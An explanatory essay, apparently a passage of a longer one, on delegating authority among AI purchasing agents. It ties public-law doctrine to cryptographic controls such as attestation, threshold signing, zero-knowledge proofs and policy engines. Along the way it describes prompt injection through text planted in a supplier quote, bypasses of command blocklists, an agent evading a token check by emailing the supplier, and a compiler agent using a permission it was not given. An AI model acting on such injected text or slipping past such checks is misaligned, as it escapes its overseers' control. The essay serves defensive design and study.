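Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision cannot stay the same when computers carry out some or all of the process without human thought. The majority's test lets a public body disown a letter because its staff failed to read it. Justice Kerr's view seems fairer to recipients, who cannot know what an official was thinking.

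Under that test, S's grant to P might not be anyone's decision, even if every signature is valid. The council could reply that the director made the decision when setting up O. Casale says English law has no such two-part test, but Sales expects courts to have to decide whether an automated result counts as a decision under the relevant statute.

### An arbitrator who relied on invented cases

The maxim against sub-delegation came up in connection with AI in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). A residential care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. An arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline in the parties' agreement. But the legal article and rulings he cited to support his reasoning did not exist.

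In April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. He agreed with the health authority that using AI is not itself a legal ground for annulment. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision, and writing the reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong when they try to justify it.

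The health authority argued that, without expert evidence, the judge could not find that the arbitrator had used AI. The judge disagreed, and inferred from the invented sources that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and failed to review the result. He distinguished two immigration cases in which officers had used Chinook, an Excel-based tool for displaying applicants' files, because the evidence in those cases showed that the officers had made the decisions themselves.

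In a 2026 comment also titled *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, Marco Falco of the law firm Torkin Manes writes that the court relied on the maxim. He concludes that the maxim prevents adjudicators from delegating decisions to AI. The judgment is narrower than his conclusion. The maxim appears only in a quotation from the Supreme Court of Canada, as one of several supports for the ruling, which also include the parties' choice of arbitrator, the secrecy of deliberations and public confidence in arbitration. The judge also accepted the use of research assistants and clerks, and wrote that an award might survive if the arbitrator's use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue.

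The judge set aside the award even though its result may have been correct. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar deadline in another contract, and the judge rejected the argument that this result was contrary to public policy. He still ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Similarly, P's order might meet every limit on price and supplier and still be invalid because the wrong agent decided on it. A policy engine that checks only the order's contents would not detect this defect.

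The case concerned a private arbitration, not a statutory power. The judge left open whether a court hearing an appeal or judicial review could uphold a sound decision despite such a fault. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether one AI agent can validly grant authority to another.

### When an act without authority is void

Suppose the council discovers at 11:00 that the director had no power to let O bring in other agents. By then, S has given P a permission, P has ordered bearings from supplier A, and the council has paid for them.

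Public bodies have only the powers that the law gives them, so an act outside those powers is in principle void, as if it had never happened. In practice, people usually have to treat it as valid until a court sets it aside. A challenger in England normally has no more than three months to apply for judicial review, and an act that nobody challenges in time may remain in effect. Since 2022, English courts have also been able to delay setting an act aside, or to set it aside only for the future.

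Automation could make a challenge easier to win. Sales argued in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024) that if a public body cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision was unlawful and require a human official to make it again.

An invalid act does not always invalidate later acts that relied on it. Gerry Adams's convictions for attempting to escape from lawful custody were quashed because his custody had never been lawful. But in *Percy v Hall* (1997), the English Court of Appeal held that police officers who arrest people under a by-law can have a defence even if the by-law turns out to be invalid, provided they reasonably believed the people were committing an offence. The outcome depends on whether the later act required the first act to be valid or only a reasonable belief that it was.

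Software that tracks grants usually cannot make this distinction. A cascading revocation removes every permission that depended on the invalid grant, regardless of what the people involved believed. This is a sensible way to stop further orders, but it doesn't settle what should happen to the orders already placed.

### When courts preserve the act anyway

Under the de facto officer doctrine, courts sometimes uphold acts by people who had no right to their office, because the public had good reason to rely on them. In *Coppard v Customs and Excise Commissioners* (2003), a judge had heard a High Court case without the necessary authorisation. The English Court of Appeal upheld his judgment because he and others had believed he was authorised. The doctrine doesn't protect someone who knows that he lacks authority.

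The de facto officer doctrine may also not apply against someone who objects in time. In *Ryder v United States* (1995), a member of the US Coast Guard challenged the appointment of the military judges hearing his appeal while the case was still before them. The Supreme Court refused to treat their judgment as valid under the doctrine and gave him a new hearing.

The de facto officer doctrine would probably not save P's order. In *Norton v Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court held that nobody can be a de facto officer without a lawful office to occupy, and P has no office. It is also unclear what would count as an honest belief by P. The doctrine fits better if the director's appointment was defective, because it might then preserve the director's acts, including the decision to set up O.

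A technical system could imitate the doctrine by honouring orders that a supplier accepted before learning of the fault and refusing later ones. It would need a reliable record of when the supplier accepted each order and when the supplier received notice of the fault. It would also need an exception for agents under an attacker's control, so that the attacker could not benefit from a rule meant to protect people who acted honestly.

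### Approval after the event

The council might instead ratify the order, which means adopting it afterwards as its own. It can do this only if it could have authorised the order beforehand. In *Barnard*, the case about the suspended dockers, Lord Justice Denning reasoned that a board with no power to delegate a suspension could not ratify one either, because ratification has the same effect as prior permission. If the statute requires the director to choose suppliers personally, the council therefore cannot make P's order valid by approving it later.

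Ratification can also come too late. In *Federal Election Commission v NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the commission needed the Solicitor General's permission to ask the US Supreme Court to hear a case, but filed its request without it. The Solicitor General gave permission after the filing deadline, and the Court held that this did not make the request valid.

Unlike ratification, a new signed grant doesn't apply retroactively. If the council gives P a valid permission at 11:30, P can place its next order, but the chain it used for its earlier order remains invalid. To adopt the earlier order, the council should sign a separate statement that identifies that order and gives the actual date of signing. Backdating the new grant would make the earlier order look valid from the start and hide the fault from an auditor.

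### Suppliers who relied on appearances

Supplier A might argue that the council made O look like an authorised buyer. This argument often works against a private company. Under the ordinary law of apparent authority, a company that makes somebody appear authorised is bound by what that person agrees with an outsider who reasonably relies on the appearance. If O belonged to a company, the supplier could argue that it accepted grants signed by the finance service because the company had asked it to.

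Apparent authority generally doesn't bind a public body exercising statutory powers, because officials could otherwise extend those powers by exceeding them. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill* (1947), a government insurer's local representatives had told farmers in Idaho that their wheat was covered, but the regulations excluded most of it. After a drought destroyed the crop, the US Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay. English law tends to be less strict about ordinary contracts that a public body has the power to make, so supplier A's chances would depend partly on the country.

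Companies can also be liable for their software on other grounds. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the airline was liable for careless misinformation, so the ruling does not establish that a chatbot can make or delegate contracts on a company's behalf.

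Revoking P's permission does not reverse the payment. The council would have to ask for the money back or sue, and supplier A could claim the value of any bearings that the council kept. In *Auckland Harbour Board v R* (1924), the Privy Council held that New Zealand's government could recover public money paid without parliament's authority.

In such a dispute, a signed chain could show why the supplier trusted P, and a timestamp could show that the supplier accepted the order before 11:00. But if suppliers could check the council's register, and it showed that O had no right to delegate, a supplier that never checked would find it harder to argue that its reliance was reasonable.

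## What cryptography can enforce and what rests on policy

In the council's dispute, a valid chain could show that S granted P a permission, but not that the purchasing director had the power to let O bring in other agents. For each check, the table below lists what a signature proves, what the verifier must learn elsewhere and what somebody must decide.

| Check | What a signature proves | Outside state needed | Where someone must judge |
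|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Somebody with the issuer's private key signed this exact text | The trust root's public key | Which trust roots to accept |
| Chain integrity | Each holder's key signed the next grant | None for a full chain; delegation records if a server reissues tokens | Which agents may receive grants |
| Narrowing of scope | Nobody has altered the terms, so the verifier can compare them | Agreed definitions of the terms | How much the next agent needs |
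| Expiry | The issuer set this expiry time | A clock | How long the task should take |
| Revocation | The issuer made the grant | Current news of withdrawals | What to do when the news doesn't arrive |
| Shared limits | Each agent has its own limit | A running total for all the agents | How large the total should be |
| Purpose | The issuer wrote down this purpose | A record of the task and earlier actions | Whether this use serves the purpose |
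| Whether the issuer ought to have granted | The issuer did grant | What the issuer knew at the time | Whether the grant was wise, and whose decision it was |

With a full chain, supplier A can settle the first four rows using a public key, a clock and agreed definitions. Revocation and shared limits depend on events after the issuer signs. The company can sign its revocation notices and running totals to prevent forgery, but a signature on a total from 11:00 can't show that nobody has spent anything since. In the last two rows, somebody has to choose and write the rule before software can apply it.

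### Proving which software holds a key

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid, correctly issued credential while running a compromised model. Remote attestation addresses this problem with a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running. For O, it could work as follows:

1. **Measurement.** O's program starts in an enclave, an area of the machine that the hardware isolates from other software. The hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads.
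2. **Quote.** The program creates a key pair inside the enclave and requests a quote, a statement signed by the hardware. The quote contains the measurement, a hash of O's new public key and a fresh random number from whoever asked for proof.
3. **Verification.** The recipient checks the hardware maker's signature, compares the measurement with that of the approved program and confirms the random number. If everything matches, the approved program holds the private key.

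*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used attestation to prove that a safety filter had run before an agent answered. The attestation quotes contained a hash of the input and the answer instead of a key. Verification caught all 210 simulated attacks, which changed the filter's code, the quote or the answer. Running inside the enclave made the filters and the agent's answers 25–38% slower. Creating a quote took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The enclave server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary server that could run the same agent.

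The proof didn't cover the developer's agent, which loaded after the measurement and so wasn't identified in the quote, or the language model, which ran on another company's servers. Jin and colleagues also warn that proving that the filter ran does not prove safety. One of the filters caught only 54% of unsafe content.

Measuring the model itself would help only partly, because a hash of its weights identifies the model but can't be used to predict what it will do with a particular quote from a supplier. Text planted in that quote can change O's behaviour without changing the measurement. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) refuses to run an agent if its model, tools or system prompt differ from the approved version, but in the paper's simulation it doesn't repeat the check for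 agents that the request reaches later. Each agent in a chain from O to S to P would need to be checked.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, combined a quote with a signed record of an agent's action. In a test on an emulated security chip, the software detected a swapped model measurement, an old quote and a forged outcome. The emulation shows that the procedure works, but it does not show that real hardware would resist an attacker. Sokolov stresses that even a perfect result does not show whether the action was authorised.

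*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to cover behaviour too, by attesting whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. Somebody has to make sure those constraints are right. Attestation seems most useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that issues O's grants, because people can work out what that program will do by reading its code. They can't do this with a model's weights.

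### Requiring two of three issuers to sign

With threshold signing, *n* parties hold shares of one private key, and any *k* of them can produce a signature together. Suppose the company requires two of three agents (O, E and a budget agent F) to sign every large grant.

A simple way to split a key so that any two of three agents can recover it is to make the key the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7 and the line is *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, the agents' shares are *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 13 and *f*(3) = 16. Any two shares determine the line. From O's 10 and F's 16, the slope is (16 − 10)/2 = 3, so the key is 10 − 3 = 7. One share alone is compatible with every possible key. Real schemes use very large numbers and modular arithmetic, and the agents combine partial signatures without assembling the key. Supplier A checks the single combined signature with one public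 key.

A thief who steals F's share cannot sign anything alone, and if F crashes, O and E can still sign. The protection against bad decisions is less certain. If each agent wrongly approves a bad grant with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two approve it is

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³.

For *q* = 0.1, this is 0.028, so the threshold cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If all three run the same model and always err together, the rate stays at 10%, even though the signature is still valid.

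Errors by the same model tend to coincide. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on facts, mathematics, code and common misconceptions. They estimated how strongly errors were linked, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. When one model voted repeatedly, the median estimate was 1.00, and a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote.

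Different models do better, but their errors are still linked. Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. In their simplest model, where every agent has accuracy *p* and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*)

as the number of agents grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.9 and *ρ* = 0.6, the limit is about 4.9%. Even an unlimited number of approvers would therefore only halve the error rate of a single agent. None of the tests involved granting permissions, so the company would have to measure its own agents' errors.

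Choosing better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. In one comparison, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

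Approvers can also share a source of information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) counts the smallest number of faults that could affect enough approvers to authorise an action. If three of five approvals are enough and three approvers read the same out-of-date record, that number is one. The paper proves that adding approvers without requiring more approvals can never increase the number, because the original three can still authorise the action.

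In the purchasing example, O, E and F might all read the same false entry that supplier B is approved. The company could instead have O check the quote, E the stock records and F the accounts, and require all three to sign. But He and Yu's count covers only the faults somebody has listed, so it would miss a shared source that nobody knew about. They tested their method with calculations and simulations, not in a working company. For large payments, a fixed rule or a person with separate information would probably add more protection than a fourth language model.

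### Proving compliance without revealing the details

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. S could prove to supplier A that its order is within its limit without disclosing the limit, which the supplier might otherwise use to set its price.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system for the reverse case, with a public limit and a private amount. One agent proves to another that a client's $7.35 million order is below a $10 million cap. It first commits to the amount *v* by computing

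*C* = *vG* + *rH*,

where *G* and *H* are public points on an elliptic curve and *r* is a secret random number. The commitment *C* hides the amount, and the agent cannot later claim that it committed to a different one. The recipient can compute (cap × *G*) − *C*, which is a commitment to cap − *v*, without learning *v*. The agent then proves that both *v* and cap − *v* lie between 0 and 2³². If the order exceeded the cap, cap − *v* would be negative and the second proof would fail.

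For 32-bit numbers, Gopalakrishna reports 6.2 milliseconds to create a proof and 1.0 to verify it, with a proof size of 608 bytes. In the detailed results, these figures are for one range statement. The cap needs two, so the full check may take about twice as long, which is still short compared with a call to a language model.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a slower prototype that also hides the agent's plan and private attributes. The prototype took 352 milliseconds to create a proof and 309 to verify it. These times include starting the software for each run, so they can't be compared directly with Gopalakrishna's.

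A valid proof concerns only the value S committed to, not the company's accounts, so S could commit to a false number. Gopalakrishna addresses this by combining the proof with attestation of the program that read the value, but tested the combination only with a simulated attestation authority. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that the agent may carry out a different request from the one it proved acceptable, and that the encoded rule may not be the one the organisation intended. As with signed orders, the recipient must also keep track of used request numbers.

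Their prototype handles a single agent. For a delegation chain, P would also have to prove that its scope lies within S's, and S that its scope lies within O's. The rule must also be precise enough to express as arithmetic, which is possible for "at most 4,000 euros" but not for "a sensible purchase for the Lyon plant". Proving that a language model computed its answer correctly takes far more computation, and still wouldn't show that the answer was wise. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

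### When the holder is updated, copied or rolled back

A grant names S, but S may not remain the same agent while the grant is in force. The company may update S's model, start a second copy of S to handle more work, or restore last week's version after a fault. The effect on the grant depends on what the grant is tied to.

| Change to S | Grant tied to a key | Grant tied to measured software | Zhu and Wang's design |
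|---|---|---|---|
| Update | The new version can use the grant if it has the key | The grant stops working, even after a harmless fix | The old version stops, and the new one gets at most what is left |
| Copy | Every copy with the key can use the full grant | Every copy passes, because the measurements match | The copies divide what is left |
| Rollback | The old version can use the grant if it has the key | The old version passes if its measurement is still approved | The old software returns as a new holder, without its earlier authority |

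Zhu and Wang's work on self-modifying agents treats every running version as a separate principal. Their example is an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two successors. If each inherits the grant, the two can spend 200 between them, although each stays within the original limit. The design therefore keeps a central ledger, which requires that

*c* + Σ*bᵢ* ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the original grant, *c* is what all versions have already spent, and *bᵢ* is what active version *i* may still spend. If S has spent 1,500 of its 4,000 euros and splits into two copies, the copies might get 1,500 and 1,000.

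The ledger stops the old version and activates its successors in one indivisible step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both versions able to place orders. The update also needs approval from someone outside the proposer's control, no matter how many approvers the proposer controls. Reinstating the old software doesn't recover money that S has already spent.

This seems the right default for agents, because a new model may handle the same permission quite differently. But every routine update then needs an approval, which the company will be tempted to automate. The prototype also doesn't let two active versions hold the same permission, so two copies of S couldn't both order from supplier A.

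The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 planned cases in each of two setups and passed 16 tests that interrupted it partway through a change. It doesn't verify signatures, so the results support the ledger's rules but not the authentication a real system would need.

### Why cryptography can't make sure the check runs

An enforcement point, such as the company's gateway, has to meet three conditions, which come from a 1972 report by James Anderson for the US Air Force:

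- Every request must go through it.
- Nobody it controls may be able to alter it.
- It must be small enough for people to examine and test thoroughly.

Cryptography helps with the second condition. Attestation can show that the approved enforcement software is running, and a signature on the rules can reveal changes to them. Gopalakrishna's system checks a rule's signature every time it reads the rule. The third condition is a reason to keep language models out of the decision, since nobody can examine a model as thoroughly as a short program.

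The first condition depends on how people have connected the system. A signature protects an order form only if the form's software checks the signature. If supplier A also accepts orders by email without a token, S can avoid the check by emailing, however well the tokens work. Gopalakrishna makes the same point about zero-knowledge proofs, which can't restrict access to a service that remains reachable without them.

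The company can keep the supplier's login in the gateway, but somebody still has to find every other login, open connection and old interface. They can never be certain that their inventory is complete, and the company's signature on it would only prove who compiled it.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes two problems that better credentials would not have fixed. Until it was patched, the coding agent Claude Code could run code from an untrusted project before the user had answered whether to trust it. The paper also reports on a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists, depending on the type of bypass.

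### Authority in the credential or in a policy engine

Designers disagree about where to make the final decision. Those who favor capabilities argue that a request should carry its own authority. This prevents an agent from using a permission that nobody attached to the request, as Hardy's compiler did when it overwrote the billing file. The recipient doesn't need to contact the issuer, and the checking program can be small. No central server can approve everything, so an attacker can't gain that power by compromising a single server.

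Capability designs do less well when the danger comes from a combination of requests. For example, a budget shared by several agents needs a running total, so the recipient depends on a server again. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a capability design that withdraws each token as soon as its subtask ends, which also requires someone to track the subtasks.

Supporters of a central policy engine point to these cases. An engine that decides every request can use the latest revocations, the running total and everything the agents have done so far. The company can change a rule once, and it applies to the next request without reissuing thousands of tokens. Auditors also have one set of decisions to examine. According to Rashidi, the Open Agent Passport design cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% by applying a strict policy before each tool call. That result assumes that nobody has compromised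 the engine.

An engine is also an attractive target for attackers, and an outage or a wrongly labelled tool can undermine it. Between companies, supplier A would have to either let the purchasing company's engine decide what A accepts or run its own engine without knowing the purchasing company's internal history.

A combined design, like Khan and Syed's, uses the credential to set the most an agent may do and the engine to decide what it may do now. A mistake in the engine then can't give S permission to pay, provided the supplier checks the chain itself, and a stolen credential is still subject to the engine's current rules. Zhou and Zhang regard the two kinds of mechanism as complementary, since they depend on different things. Narrowing tokens requires a well-chosen scope and a recipient that verifies it, while history-based rules require a monitor that observes every relevant event.

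*Agent Authenticator* describes one way to combine cryptographic enforcement with policy. The component that holds the agent's keys enforces limits before it signs, and a company's identity service can set higher-level policy. The software that runs the agent takes the address of the service being contacted from the live encrypted connection, so the model can request an action but can't have a signature meant for supplier A addressed to supplier B.

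Using both credentials and a policy engine costs more to run than using one, and their rules may conflict. A purchasing agent could need only a credential to read quotes, but both a credential and the policy engine's approval to place orders. In an open market with no shared policy engine, agents would have to rely mainly on credentials, with low limits and short lifetimes.

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare capability designs and isolation systems on the same benchmark, so there is little direct evidence about which design works better. All the enforcement mechanisms in the review assume an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in the policy. If the finance service sets O's limit at 100,000 euros when it meant 10,000, the credential will carry the wrong limit and the engine may enforce it perfectly.
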